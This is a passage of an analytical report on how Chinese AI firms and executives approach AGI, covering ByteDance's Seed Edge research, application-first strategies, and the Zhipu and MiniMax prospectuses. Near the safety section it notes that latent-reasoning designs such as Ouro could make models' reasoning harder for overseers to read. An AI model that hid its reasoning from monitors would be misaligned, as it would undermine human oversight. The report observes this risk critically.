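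The best-known exchange came at the end, when the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao said the probability was quite high, provided that China could make advanced chips, sell to businesses and find more people willing to take risks on unproven ideas. Lin called it a dangerous question, because speakers at such events aren't supposed to discourage the audience. He talked about the obstacles and didn't give a figure until Li pressed him. He then said 20%, which he considered "already very optimistic".

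Lin's main reason was computing power. He thought the United States had 10 to 100 times as much as China, and that American companies put a great deal of theirs into next-generation research. At Alibaba, serving existing customers used most of the company's computing power. Lin thought the shortage might have one advantage, because it forces engineers to design software and hardware together.

K3 makes the figure look a little low if we judge by model quality alone. Tang had warned at the forum that the gap with America might still be widening, but six months later a Chinese startup had come close to the best closed models. However, Li asked about the leading company, and K3 is an example of catching up, which Yao said Chinese teams already did well. Lin's doubt about computing power also still applied. In May, Liang put DeepSeek at about a twentieth of American computing power, which is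 within Lin's range. The forecast covers January 2029 to January 2031, so no 2026 release could prove it right or wrong, and one engineer's guess on a stage is too rough to justify two significant figures.

Most of the discussion of danger at the forum came from an academic, Zhang Bo (张钹), a senior computer scientist at Tsinghua. He said in his closing speech that people want AI to take on harder tasks but also fear that it will surpass them and become a new kind of subject. He said they fear machines with consciousness more than machines that act or machines that bear responsibility. He added that company leaders may not need to think that far ahead, but they do have to consider alignment and governance. He also argued that governing the researchers and users matters more than governing the machines. ChinaTalk's translation covers about half of the original transcript, so the panellists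 may have said more about risk than it shows.

### Investors asking the questions

Li Guangmi, who founded a venture capital firm, appears to be the "guangmi" among the three people who interviewed Yang for Overseas Unicorn in 2024. The interview covers chips, rivals, hiring and business models in detail, and turns to AI's effect on society near the end, in a question that opens with the cost of training. The interviewers also asked what story a model company should tell, and Yang replied, "How to tell a story depends on the mindset of the investors."

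Moonshot was completing a funding round of more than US$1 billion when Yang spoke to Tencent News, and he declined to discuss it. A founder who is raising money benefits from sounding confident to investors. When the interviewer asked for the probability that scaling would ultimately fail, Yang said "about 0", a stronger claim than the evidence supported then or supports now.

Yang's November conversation with reporters took place at the launch of a mathematics model, while investors in his previous company were pursuing an arbitration case against him. Reporters asked about departing staff, competition with ByteDance and whether scaling had hit a wall. The published extract contains no questions about danger, and Yang didn't raise the subject.

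Tencent News was the exception, asking Yang several questions about danger during a fundraising round. He answered each in a sentence or two. We know more about Yang's view of risk than Liang's largely because that journalist asked him about it. At the Tsinghua panel, Li ended by calling for more capital and computing power for China's AGI industry.

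## ByteDance's long-term research programmes

ByteDance's leaders seldom talk about AGI in public. For most of 2025 and 2026, outsiders had to work out the company's aims from a research programme called Seed Edge, its recruitment notices and press reports of staff meetings. On 3 December 2026 Zhu Wenjia (朱文佳), who leads post-training for ByteDance's large models, gave a fuller account at an awards ceremony for young researchers. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reports that this was the first time a manager at Seed, the company's AI research division, had systematically explained its technical thinking to outsiders.

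### Seed Edge's research directions

ByteDance Seed announced the programme on 23 January 2025 in *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI*, a post it filed under "Recruitment". Seed wanted "breakthroughs in general intelligence" from long-term, uncertain and bold research, but it didn't define general intelligence. It named five research directions, which it later revised, and by November 2026 its *Seed Edge* page listed four.

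| Direction | Plan in early 2025 | Plan in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | Much more reinforcement learning, and longer thinking before an answer | Rewards from within the model, initiative, memory and learning during use |
| Perception | One system that both understands and generates; world models that go beyond language | Extracting knowledge from huge amounts of very noisy data, such as video |
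| Model and hardware design | Models built around the next generation of chips | The same, with long-term memory and real-time interaction |
| Learning methods | Replacements for today's standard training methods | No longer a separate direction |
| Next kind of scaling | A successor to larger pre-training and longer thinking | No longer a separate direction |
| Agents | Not yet a direction | Acting on sights and speech, and using tools flexibly |

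Seed Edge's reasoning plan followed OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that works through a problem before answering. Seed Edge proposed giving reinforcement learning as much computing power as pre-training, the long first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and receives rewards for good results.

The perception plan resembles Jiang Daxin's route to a world model at StepFun. Seed argued that language limits how intelligent a model can become, so a model should also learn from raw data about the real world. The hardware plan was based on the observation that much of the Transformer's efficiency comes from how well it suits today's chips. A design that suited the next generation of chips equally well could have the same advantage.

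The plan for new learning methods was the most radical. Large language models learn by predicting the next token, and back-propagation traces each error back through the network to calculate how to change each parameter. Seed Edge wanted something more efficient than either, and ByteDance Seed suggested comparing how models learn with how living things do. It also raised a question about the next kind of scaling but didn't propose an answer.

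The topics on the 2026 list, such as agents and real-time interaction, are closer to what ByteDance could put in a product. The list also includes learning during use, which is similar to Liang Wenfeng's continual learning.

### How it differs from work on the next model

Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Seed Edge, Doubling Down on AGI Research* describes Seed Edge as longer-term and more fundamental than pre-training or improving the next model. ByteDance had previously tried to develop models quickly with fewer resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches Seed Edge for AI innovation aiming for AGI* (2025), which drew on the Chinese outlet LatePost.

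Seed Edge manages its own computing power and allocates it project by project. Without such an arrangement, research competes with paying customers for chips, as Lin Junyang said it did at Alibaba.

Its researchers also have longer to produce results. Seed promises "no OKRs or semi-annual reviews" on its page (OKRs are the "objectives and key results" that many technology companies set for their staff). Zhu said ByteDance had abolished performance reviews for the unit altogether, but the page still mentions evaluation over a longer period. ByteDance gives its strongest protection to one group, whereas Liang gives DeepSeek's staff in general time for research they choose themselves.

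Seed Edge's research subjects overlap with those of other Seed teams. Seed's language model team also studies reasoning, memory and learning, and ByteDance Seed expects it to find practical uses for the results. The Information reports that a world models project led by Zhou Chang belongs to the wider Seed department. Seed Edge differs mostly in how much time its researchers have and how managers judge their work.

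### What Liang, Wu and Zhang told staff

Liang Rubo, ByteDance's chief executive, told a company-wide meeting in February 2025 that the company had been slow to recognise the opportunity in large language models. Leading startups had begun work on these models between 2018 and 2021, but ByteDance didn't discuss models such as GPT in its half-yearly technical review until 2023, as Lv (2025) reported in *ByteDance’s Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage*. The first of the three AI goals presented at the meeting was to explore the upper limit of intelligence, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development*.

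The "upper limit of intelligence" (智能上限) has since become ByteDance's usual phrase for its ambition. Zhu used it alongside AGI without defining either term. The phrase describes a direction better than a target, because nobody could tell when a company had reached that limit.

A year later Liang gave staff a more commercial goal. Sun (2026) reported that he chose "Scaling New Heights" as the company's keyword for 2026 and said that the peak was the Doubao and Dola AI products. He was addressing the whole company, and most of ByteDance's employees don't train models, so the message doesn't show that he had given up the research goal.

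Wu Yonghui's own words to staff about the upper limit are not well documented, though his appointment is easier to confirm. He became Seed's head of foundational research in February 2025, after serving as a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, where he worked on the Gemini models. He reports to Liang, according to Tech Buzz China's *WU Yonghui (吴永辉)* (2026).

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly takes a close interest in the research. TechNode reports that he talks to experts and encourages work on basic questions, and Pandaily reports that he often meets AI researchers and studies technical papers. By 2026 he was deeply involved in Seed's core technical reviews, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in HK01's *字節跳動張一鳴拒走捷徑* (2026).

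Zhang's best-known remarks come from a Seed staff meeting in July 2026. When other managers were discussing why ByteDance didn't use distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one), Zhang reportedly said that AI development requires "long-termism and delayed gratification", and that ByteDance should accept some short-term losses for long-term goals. Reuters reported these words in *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*, citing a state-backed Chinese outlet that cited sources inside the company. Zhu's talk later confirmed the policy, but not Zhang's exact words.

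Seed has always been a separate unit whose head reports directly to top management, and its staff have their own incentive scheme, known as "Doubao shares". ByteDance set up Seed Edge and hired Wu within weeks of each other in early 2025. By December 2026 it had spun off its drug discovery team as a separate company, Anew Labs, which has four preclinical drug projects. Zhu said a separate company could adapt more flexibly to the biotechnology industry.

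### Zhu Wenjia's case for doing it the slow way

Zhu gave two reasons for refusing to distil. The first is that he expects distillation to stop working, because future models will do more of their thinking internally and the written reasoning that rivals can copy will become stranger and less useful.

He considered the second reason more important. If a team adds several trillion tokens of good distilled data during post-training, the model improves quickly, but the team can no longer tell whether its own pre-training was any good, so it doesn't learn how to build a better model itself. The argument is convincing for a company that wants to lead, but much less so for one that only needs a good chatbot soon.

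ByteDance may have had another reason for refusing to distil other companies' models. American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, and the US Treasury secretary has warned of financial sanctions and trade blacklists. Zhu didn't mention this in the full text published in 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed首次披露AGI路线* (2026). Whatever the motive, the refusal is closer to commercial restraint than to restraint in developing AI, because ByteDance accepts a temporary disadvantage to become better at building AI.

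In the same talk, Zhu said that ByteDance had not invested in any other company that develops general models because it wanted to concentrate its resources on scaling. Seed's next model will have many more parameters and need more data. Zhu cited an industry guess that the leading foreign laboratories pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use. At least half of those tokens may be synthetic, meaning that models wrote them. A company might have to generate, and pay for, 1,000 trillion tokens to get 100 trillion usable ones.

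Zhu admitted that ByteDance was well behind those laboratories and couldn't be sure of catching up. He said the company might suffer serious consequences if it insisted on its own research and fell behind. Business risk was the only kind of danger he discussed. He hoped AGI would cure diseases, discover materials and reveal new laws of physics, and he compared the present wave of AI to the scientific revolution of the 16th and 17th centuries. He did not appeal to national goals, though he expected Chinese chips to become important for large-scale training. Seed had already pre-trained one family of open models on them.

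His audience helps explain the tone. The ceremony awarded 24 young researchers 200,000 yuan each, according to IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026). ByteDance would presumably like to hire them, and Zhu spent part of the talk on how freely its researchers can work. He closed in English with "Because it is there", George Mallory's reason for wanting to climb Everest.

### What has come out of it

Seed Edge has at least two public results. In October 2025 its researchers released Ouro, a set of four small open models. An ordinary model runs its input through its layers once for each token it writes. Ouro uses the same layers several times, so it can do more computation without more parameters. It therefore does some of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of written words. Researchers call this latent reasoning.

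Ouro is an attempt at a different design, and it fits the programme's aims well. 邓 and 张 mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a similar architecture. If OpenAI confirmed this, Seed's work on Ouro would look far-sighted. But Zhu said Seed had begun exploring looped models in 2024, before Seed Edge existed, so the programme may have protected the idea but not originated it. He also argued that small models have a low ceiling on unusual problems. If so, the design needs to be tested in a large model, and he didn't say that Seed had built one.

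EdgeBench followed in July 2026. It is a set of 134 long tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific discovery and formal mathematics. Each task keeps an agent working for at least 12 hours and gives it detailed feedback. Seed found that agents improve along an S-shaped curve when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and that newer generations of models learned faster, with the speed roughly doubling every three months.

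Zhu called the curve a new scaling law, which would make it a candidate for the successor that Seed Edge set out to find. But an S-shaped curve flattens, so giving the same agent more time eventually brings little improvement. An agent can also improve during a task by keeping good notes and then lose those gains when the task ends, which would fall short of continual learning. Seed has released 51 of the tasks, so outsiders can check only part of the result.

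It is unclear how much credit Seed Edge deserves. Its page lists EdgeBench as one of its achievements, but Seed's language model team also lists the benchmark among its own. ByteDance encourages work across teams, which makes the programme harder to judge.

### The missing headcount and budget

ByteDance promises Seed Edge "ample" computing power but doesn't specify how many chips, and its public pages don't list the number of researchers in the group.

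ByteDance's company-wide spending figures don't show how much goes to Seed Edge. When news of Seed Edge broke, ByteDance had just denied a plan to spend more than US$12 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Yicai's *ByteDance Sets Up AGI Research Team, Report Says*. Pandaily later put the year's budget for AI computing at 90 billion yuan or more, about the same amount. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that managers were considering capital spending of US$70 billion for that year and US$100 billion for 2027. Most of this could go to running Doubao and other products, so higher total spending wouldn't necessarily mean more chips for Seed Edge.

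### Safety in the research plans

Neither version of the Seed Edge programme includes safety as a direction. The word "alignment" appears once in the 2025 plan, as part of a training method that Seed hoped to replace with a more efficient one. The plan also proposed explainability research, which is close to the interpretability work that Tang Jie wants to fund for safety, but Seed wanted to use it to find out where a model's ability to learn comes from. Seed's language model team studies interpretability too, as a basic question in building models.

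Seed may still have safety researchers. ByteDance almost certainly employs people to prevent banned or harmful answers, because it runs a popular chatbot under Chinese content rules. The Ouro paper also reportedly includes a test of harmful answers, though this should be checked against the paper. Such work mostly addresses misuse, and ByteDance doesn't present it as part of the route to AGI.

Research plans and job notices are good evidence of what a company wants people to work on, but not of what its leaders believe about the consequences, because a recruiter has little reason to mention the founder's fears. In 2026, Youjie Li, who works on Seed's training systems, used recruitment slides with the motto "Advancing the Frontier of Intelligence, In Service of Humanity". The motto is a hopeful statement about who will benefit, but it doesn't show whether anyone at ByteDance worries about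 losing control of AI.

In his talk, Zhu predicted that models' written reasoning would become harder to read as they did more of their thinking internally. Ouro is an early step in that direction, and late in 2025 Seed also developed Recycler, a design that reuses a model's internal states so that less information is lost in putting thoughts into words. Safety researchers often read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is cheating or pursuing the wrong goal, so if Zhu is right, people will find it harder to supervise the models Seed hopes to build. He raised the loss of readable reasoning only as a reason why copying other companies' models would stop being worthwhile.

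## Executives who put applications before AGI

Several Chinese technology executives think effort should go into products rather than AGI. ByteDance, by contrast, shields some of its researchers from product deadlines so that they can work towards AGI.

| Executive | Position | Latest dated statement | Change in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robin Li, Baidu | Doubts that one model can be best at everything; judges AI by its applications | May 2026: count the agents people use each day | Same priority, more talk of "self-evolution" |
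| Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | Expects AGI, but probably no single winner | December 2026: AI will displace more than 40% of jobs | More worried about jobs |
| Joe Tsai, Alibaba | Fast adoption matters more than the most advanced model | September 2026: productivity and "value creation" | None apparent |
| Ren Zhengfei, Huawei | AI should raise output in industry and farming | December 2025: the same, for the next three to five years | Unclear |
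| Zhou Hongyi, 360 | Reportedly favours specialised models | March 2024 | Unclear |
| Tencent's leadership | Reportedly in no hurry | May 2023 | Unclear, though the company has invested in AGI research |

Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI changed course most sharply, and did so before 2026. In October 2024 Lee promised that the company would "never abandon pre-training", according to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024). That December he predicted AGI in about seven years (Sun, *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*, 2024). Weeks later, 01.AI stopped pre-training its largest models. Lee said that staff who still dreamed of AGI were welcome to join the company's joint laboratory with Alibaba, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*. He still expected AGI but had decided that his company couldn't afford to build it.

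Li's priorities have been steadier. In early 2026 he again told Baidu's staff that applications matter most, and one of the four types of agent he described was "self-evolving" (KrASIA, 2026). In May he made self-evolution the theme of his keynote at Baidu's developer conference (TechNode, 2026). An agent can keep improving its answer to a business problem without producing a better model, so self-evolution doesn't necessarily mean recursive self-improvement, though the terms sound similar.

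Tencent's leaders are harder to classify. Pony Ma, the chief executive, reportedly played down the need for haste in AI, telling shareholders in May 2023 that bringing out the light bulb a month earlier matters little in the long run. But the company has since hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and backed DeepSeek's fundraising, so it now pays for AGI research.

### AGI as a goal too vague to steer by

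Li made this argument to Time in November 2025, in an interview published as *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026). He said he doesn't think about AGI a lot and isn't convinced that one model can be better than everyone at everything. He added that even someone as clever as Einstein can't solve a problem without knowing it exists. A brilliant model in a data centre wouldn't know about an unrecorded fault on a production line.

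Baidu therefore starts with its products and trains its Ernie models in the skills those products require. One of these skills is creative writing, because Baidu's "digital humans" need persuasive scripts to sell goods in live video streams.

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek sees the same gap but concludes that the next step is a model that can learn on the job. Li's objection holds until somebody works out how to build such a model, which would greatly weaken it.

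Li also sets an unusually high bar for AGI. Many Chinese labs would use the term for a system that could do most office work, even if it weren't the best at any of it. Liang says people can aim at AGI without agreeing on a definition.

A separate objection is that AGI is too far away, though how much this matters depends on the company. Lee forecasts AGI around the end of 2031, which is a long time for a startup that has to become profitable soon, but Baidu and Alibaba could plan that far ahead.

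### Value from use, not from the best model

Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai said in 2025 that the AI race "is not about who has the smartest kids" and that what counts is whether models are useful and make economic sense, according to Alizila's *Joe Tsai on Alibaba’s AI Leadership*. In March 2026, he told the China Development Forum in Beijing that AI's ultimate goal was wide adoption for the benefit of society, as Chen and Zheng reported in *Alibaba Chairman Joseph Tsai Says AI’s Ultimate Aim Is Broad Social Benefit*.

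Li's version is stronger because he explains what happens if nobody finds enough uses. He told Time that most of the value in AI goes to chipmakers, perhaps a tenth as much to model developers, and even less to applications. But applications have to earn the money that pays for the models and chips. If they don't, he said, AI is a bubble and will burst. Caixin's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026) reports that he wants the industry to count "daily active agents" instead of tokens, which measure only the cost of computing. Eddie Wu of Alibaba had cited rapid growth in tokens as a reason to consider AGI inevitable.

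Those who pursue AGI reply that application companies lose their lead when general models improve. For example, if a model loses track of long contracts, a startup can sell software that splits each contract into pieces and checks the answers. Once a new model can read the whole contract correctly, customers can stop paying the startup. Liang puts off product work for a similar reason.

Lee told the Capgemini Research Institute (2026), a consultancy's think tank, that companies pay huge sums for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic uses that revenue to buy more computing power and train stronger models. Lee uses the example to argue that business ecosystems matter more than a sudden technical leap. But it also supports the case for putting AGI first, because Anthropic needed a very good model to start the cycle.

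A better model wouldn't give its developer a hospital's records or get its software onto every worker's computer. According to América TeVé's *La rápida adopción de IA en China*, Tencent has built OpenClaw, an open agent program by an Austrian developer, into its messaging app WeChat, so it could offer its users an agent without inventing one. The reply is therefore most threatening to startups that sell a thin layer of software on top of another company's model. Tencent has much less to fear, and Baidu is somewhere in between, because a good chatbot can replace many searches.

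### Factories, low costs and quick adoption

The third argument is specific to China. Tsai says that the country's manufacturing system, the world's largest, produces huge amounts of data every day, which companies can use to train AI. Lee told Capgemini that China can make almost any kind of hardware cheaply, and that its people object less to being recorded than Europeans or Americans do. He uses a ByteDance device to record every meeting at his company, and an AI model analyses the ones he misses.

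Lee also estimates that Chinese models cost a sixth to a tenth as much as American ones. He expects closed American models to take most of the profit and cheap open models to reach most of the users, much as Apple and Android divided the smartphone market. That outcome would be good for users in poorer countries but less attractive for companies, which Lee told Fortune in November 2026 are "born to make money".

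AGI companies can accept all of this and still put general models first. Liang does, and he leaves robots for better models to develop.

The robots on show in 2026 give him some support. Graylin and colleagues describe China's hardware advantage as real and durable but find that software holds the robots back. Unitree, a leading manufacturer, still does about 80% of its assembly by hand. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in July, a robot took six minutes to make a cup of tea, according to Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up*. More factory data might fix the software, as Tsai's argument implies, or the robots might need better general models. Baidu's robotaxis, which run in about 22 cities, show that a specialised system can succeed without AGI, though driving is a narrower task than housework.

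### Whether model building can pay

In November 2023 Li called the constant redevelopment of foundation models an "enormous waste of social resources" (Fortune, 2023). Baidu already had its own model, so it would have gained if others had stopped. Tsai said at the 2026 World Government Summit in Dubai that companies that only develop open models struggle to make money from them (Alibaba, *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI*, 2026). Companies like Alibaba can give a model away and charge for the cloud computing that runs it.

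Both men were arguing for their own business models, but Tsai identified a real problem, because anyone can download an open model and sell access to it. Liang's answer is to run DeepSeek's models so cheaply that nobody can undercut the company, but his calculations include only the chips that serve customers and leave out the research for the next model.

Model developers have since done better than Lee expected. In March 2025 he predicted that China would end up with three major ones: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance (TechNode, 2025). Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot were all still competing in late 2026. Moonshot's valuation matched the US$50 billion that Campbell gave for Baidu in January, and DeepSeek's was well above it. Lee was right that the field would shrink, since WAIC's exhibition had more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer a year later.

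High valuations don't show that the business is profitable. DeepSeek's revenue is still tiny compared with its implied value. Experts quoted in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) thought investors were paying too much for Chinese AI companies. Graylin found that customers in China pay for video generation but pay very little for text, so developers increasingly depend on foreign customers. Zhipu and MiniMax also disclosed heavy losses when they went public.

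Alibaba's results fit Tsai's claim better. By March 2026, its revenue from AI products had more than doubled year on year for ten quarters in a row, according to Chen and Zheng. Wu wants cloud and AI revenue to reach US$100 billion within five years, about seven times the present level. But Alibaba is spending far more cash than it brings in.

Applications don't guarantee a profit either. A student in Macau told América TeVé that OpenClaw had built him a working company website in ten minutes for less than 5 yuan (US$0.70). This is impressive adoption, but such a low price leaves little revenue for anyone. Sixth Tone found few genuinely effective applications at WAIC, with office work the most obvious use, and reported that some founders were spending years of savings. Li had admitted in 2025 that AI had no dominant consumer application to justify the spending, but concluded that "you just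 cannot stop investing", according to the KrASIA report with that title.

Lee now sounds more hopeful about the model companies. In the November interview reported in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he compared doubts about DeepSeek's profits to earlier doubts about ByteDance and the shopping company Pinduoduo, both of which became giants.

### The price of arriving late

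Much of the disagreement is about how much a company loses by reaching AGI second. Lee compares AI research to landing on the Moon, which was hardest the first time. In an interview on NetEase, he argued that once somebody has shown that something is possible, others can do it far more easily, even without the details. By that reasoning, Chinese companies can let American ones pay for the failed experiments and follow some months later. Lee estimated the delay at six to nine months in May 2026 and six to 12 months in November.

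Lee also attributes American labs' disagreement to their need for funding. To raise hundreds of billions of dollars, he says, they have to persuade investors that the first company to reach AGI will crush all the others. Lee thinks this is possible but improbable. He told Capgemini that four American companies and two Chinese ones might instead reach AGI within months of each other.

Following the leading labs becomes harder if they stop sharing their work. Lee himself notes that Anthropic gave only top American technology companies access to some powerful versions of its Mythos model. Zhu Wenjia forecasts that distillation will stop working, which would also make following harder. Yao Shunyu gave another reason to doubt the approach at the Tsinghua forum in January, saying that Chinese teams can work out pre-training within months because somebody has proved that it works, but that few people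 will take on long-term memory or continual learning, which nobody has proved yet.

Recursive self-improvement could matter even more, because if AI speeds up AI research, a six-month lead could grow, and a strategy of following the leaders would fail when it mattered most. If Liang is right that no sudden jump is coming, latecomers have a better chance, and there is less reason to hurry than his own plans suggest.

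### Is China running a different race?

Some of these executives also claim that China as a whole pursues applications while the United States pursues AGI. Ren Zhengfei (任正非), Huawei's founder, drew this contrast on 14 November 2025, when he met winners of an international programming contest in Shanghai. According to the summary in Geopolitechs' *Huawei boss Ren Zhengfei’s Latest Remarks on AGI, Quantum, Talent, Compute*, he said the United States approaches AGI and superintelligence by asking what a human is and where society is going, while China uses AI to run mines and cement plants and make cities safer. In the Chinese minutes of the meeting, he also calls himself a layman in his guests' field.

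Li told Time that mainstream Americans treat AGI like the Manhattan Project. Fortune (2026) described Chinese companies as "industrializing the use of AI" because they have less capital, fewer chips and smaller profits at home. Speakers at an event held by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called industrial use the "second half" of the AI contest, a view that suits Chinese companies if American companies are ahead so far.

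The claim describes the government's stated priorities fairly well. Beijing's "AI Plus" policy aims to spread AI through the economy. According to a New York Times report relayed by the Greek outlet Enikos, Xi Jinping favours immediate applications partly because the population is ageing and shrinking, and robots could replace workers who retire.

Leaders of all seven companies in the opening table say they want AGI, so the claim is wrong as a description of Chinese companies. Wu, for example, announced Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence in September 2025. That same month, Tsai told an American audience that nobody could win the AI race and that the United States should concentrate on adoption instead of spending billions on larger models, according to Telecomlive's *Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai says* (2025).

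Ren's company, Huawei, also supplies the AGI effort, and its customers include DeepSeek. At WAIC it presented a system that links 8,192 chips. Graylin considers the system a workable but expensive way to train large models, and much less effective at making them cheap to run. A country interested only in cheap applications would have little use for such a system.

Li's comparison with the Manhattan Project gets the funding almost backwards. Enikos reports that private money dominates AI investment in the United States and reached US$285 billion in 2025 alone. In China, state-guided funds put more than US$184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Graylin also thinks DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on an expectation of long-term state support.

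The Chinese government also cares about frontier AI. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a global slowdown in September 2026, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China sees AI as a key part of national sovereignty and won't risk its progress in closing the gap. Haber.ba carried his comments in *Nova velika bitka SAD-a i Kine*.

There is strong evidence that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are pursuing AGI, but much less evidence that their leaders see it as a race with one winner. A company can pursue AGI without holding that view. A government's interest in frontier models also doesn't show that it is aiming at AGI, since it may want them for security or exports.

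### Doubts about strategy, not about danger

None of the four arguments depends on AGI being dangerous. When Time asked Li about American spending on research, he called it good and said it helps humanity "explore the ultimate possibilities". He wants guardrails, but he thinks regulators should stay half a step behind the technology so that they don't slow it down. Putting applications first may increase some dangers, because more agents come into use sooner. As people rushed to install OpenClaw, Chinese authorities warned several times about security risks such as data leaks.

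Lee is the clearest example of an executive who puts applications first but also warns about job losses. On 2 December 2026 he told a Fortune conference in Macau that his 2019 forecast that AI would displace about 40% of jobs within 15 years was now "very conservative". Ganglani (2026) reports in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* that Lee wants governments to tax the wealth AI creates and give the money to displaced workers. Lee added that poor countries probably won't have AI tycoons to tax.

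This is a social risk, and Lee says little about controlling AI. He also worries that AI can't be held accountable, and asked whether anyone would punish it by unplugging the machine, which presupposes that people could. He wants a human to direct the AI workers on every important task and answer for the results. He also told companies that they could add 10,000 AI workers with an IQ of 300 each, but didn't explain how the people in charge would check their work.

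Li concedes that AI will put pressure on employment in the near term. His remedy is new work such as labelling data to train AI systems, and Baidu has helped cities set up labelling centres that employ thousands of people.

Two other executives have linked adoption with safety. Han Xinyi, chief executive of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, told the China Development Forum that shared prosperity from AI depends on solving four problems, including the security of models and data and how humanity will evolve alongside AI. Zhou Hongyi (周鸿祎), founder of the security company 360, reportedly urged the government in March 2024 to support specialised industrial models. He has also reportedly argued that companies need AI models to keep other AI models in check. This is a sensible precaution, and 360 has a commercial interest in promoting it.

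## AGI claims and risk disclosures in stock market prospectuses

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in Hong Kong must publish a prospectus describing its business, owners, finances, lawsuits, plans for the money raised and the risks of buying the shares. The investment bank that sponsors the listing must investigate the company. Prospectuses are worded more cautiously than speeches because directors are liable for their contents and lawyers check them.

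Zhipu went public on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax the next day. Both listed under Chapter 18C of the stock exchange's rules, which admits specialist technology companies that fail the usual financial tests. MiniMax listed as a "pre-commercial" company because its revenue was below the HK$250 million the chapter otherwise requires. Each company had to explain, without promising too much, why investors should fund years of research.

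### How the two companies state their aim

Zhipu names AGI in the second sentence of its overview, where it traces its founding in 2019 to "the bold idea of pursuing innovation toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) in China". This wording carries little legal risk because it describes the founders' aim without promising any result. Zhipu describes its present business with the plainer phrase "general-purpose large models".

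Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu on the listing, used stronger words when it announced the deal, calling AGI Zhipu's "ultimate goal". The firm was advertising its own work, and investors had already bought their shares by then.

MiniMax opens its summary by committing itself to innovation "towards performing the full range of human intellectual tasks", including learning, reasoning, planning and applying knowledge across fields. This is close to the usual definition of AGI, a term MiniMax omits here but uses in its company profile. Its lawyers may have preferred a description to a label that people define in different ways. The word "towards" commits the company only to a direction, as it does in Zhipu's sentence.

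The exchange published drafts of both documents before the listings, with the offering details blacked out. Searching these drafts for "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence" turns up very little:

- The first eight pages of Zhipu's summary contain the term once, and "general-purpose" seven times.
- The first nine pages of MiniMax's summary don't contain it.
- Pages 59 to 112 of MiniMax's draft, which hold nearly all of its risk factors, don't contain it either.
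- Neither company uses it in the headings under which it divides up the money from the share sale.

Frequent mentions of AGI in a prospectus would not prove much about a company's commitment to it. Another company that applied to list in January 2026 sells AI systems that help banks and other businesses with operations and marketing. Its industry overview mentions AGI four times in two paragraphs and calls it "the ultimate solution for various industries". Judged by mentions alone, the company would look more committed to AGI than Zhipu or MiniMax, although it mostly builds custom software for clients.

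The wording comes from the industry overview, a standard section for which applicants pay a consultancy to describe their market. This company paid Frost & Sullivan, which also supplied market data for Zhipu, 800,000 yuan. The overview presents AGI as the next stage after AI agents but gives no date and does not explain who will build it or how. A mention of AGI in an industry overview is better evidence of how consultants describe the future than of what the company intends to do.

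The market forecasts in the two filings are for fast but ordinary growth in software sales and don't depend on AGI. Zhipu cites an estimate that China's market for large language models will grow from 5.3 billion yuan in 2024 to 101.1 billion yuan (about US$14 billion) in 2030, with businesses and public bodies accounting for most of it. MiniMax expects the global market for foundation models to exceed US$300 billion by then and cites an estimate that AI will drive 3.5% of the world's GDP. If a machine could do the full range of human intellectual tasks by 2030, both market forecasts would probably be far too low.

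### Losses, research and the money raised

The two companies were losing several times what they earned when they asked the public for money.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, 2024 | 312.4 million yuan | US$30.5 million |
| Net loss, 2024 | 2,958.0 million yuan | US$465.2 million |
| Revenue, latest period | 190.9 million yuan (first half of 2025) | US$53.4 million (first nine months of 2025) |
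| Net loss, latest period | 2,357.9 million yuan | US$512.0 million |
| Expected net proceeds | HK$4.17 billion | About HK$3.8 billion |
| Share for developing models | 70%, over three years | 70%, over five years |
| Share for products or platform | 10% | 20% |
| Remainder | Partnerships, investments and working capital | Working capital |
| Heading for safety | None | None |

The broker uSMART gives Zhipu's figures in its summary of the prospectus. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) attributes the company's loss in the first half of 2025 to sharply rising development costs.

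However, the net losses of such companies overstate what they spend on pursuing AGI. MiniMax had operating expenses of US$290.4 million in 2024 and made a small gross profit on its sales. Ordinary operations therefore leave nearly US$180 million of the year's loss unexplained. In a startup, such a gap usually comes from an accounting charge. Early investors' preferred shares count as a liability that grows as the company's value rises, and the increase is recorded as a loss.

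Research spending is the better measure. MiniMax spent US$10.6 million on research and development in 2022, US$70.0 million in 2023 and US$189.0 million in 2024, more than six times its 2024 revenue. In the first nine months of 2025 it spent US$180.3 million, or 3.4 times revenue. The ratio fell because sales grew quickly, but spending still rose 30% from the same period of 2024. MiniMax says payments to outside cloud companies for training were the main reason its operating expenses grew, but it gives no separate figure for them in its risk factors.

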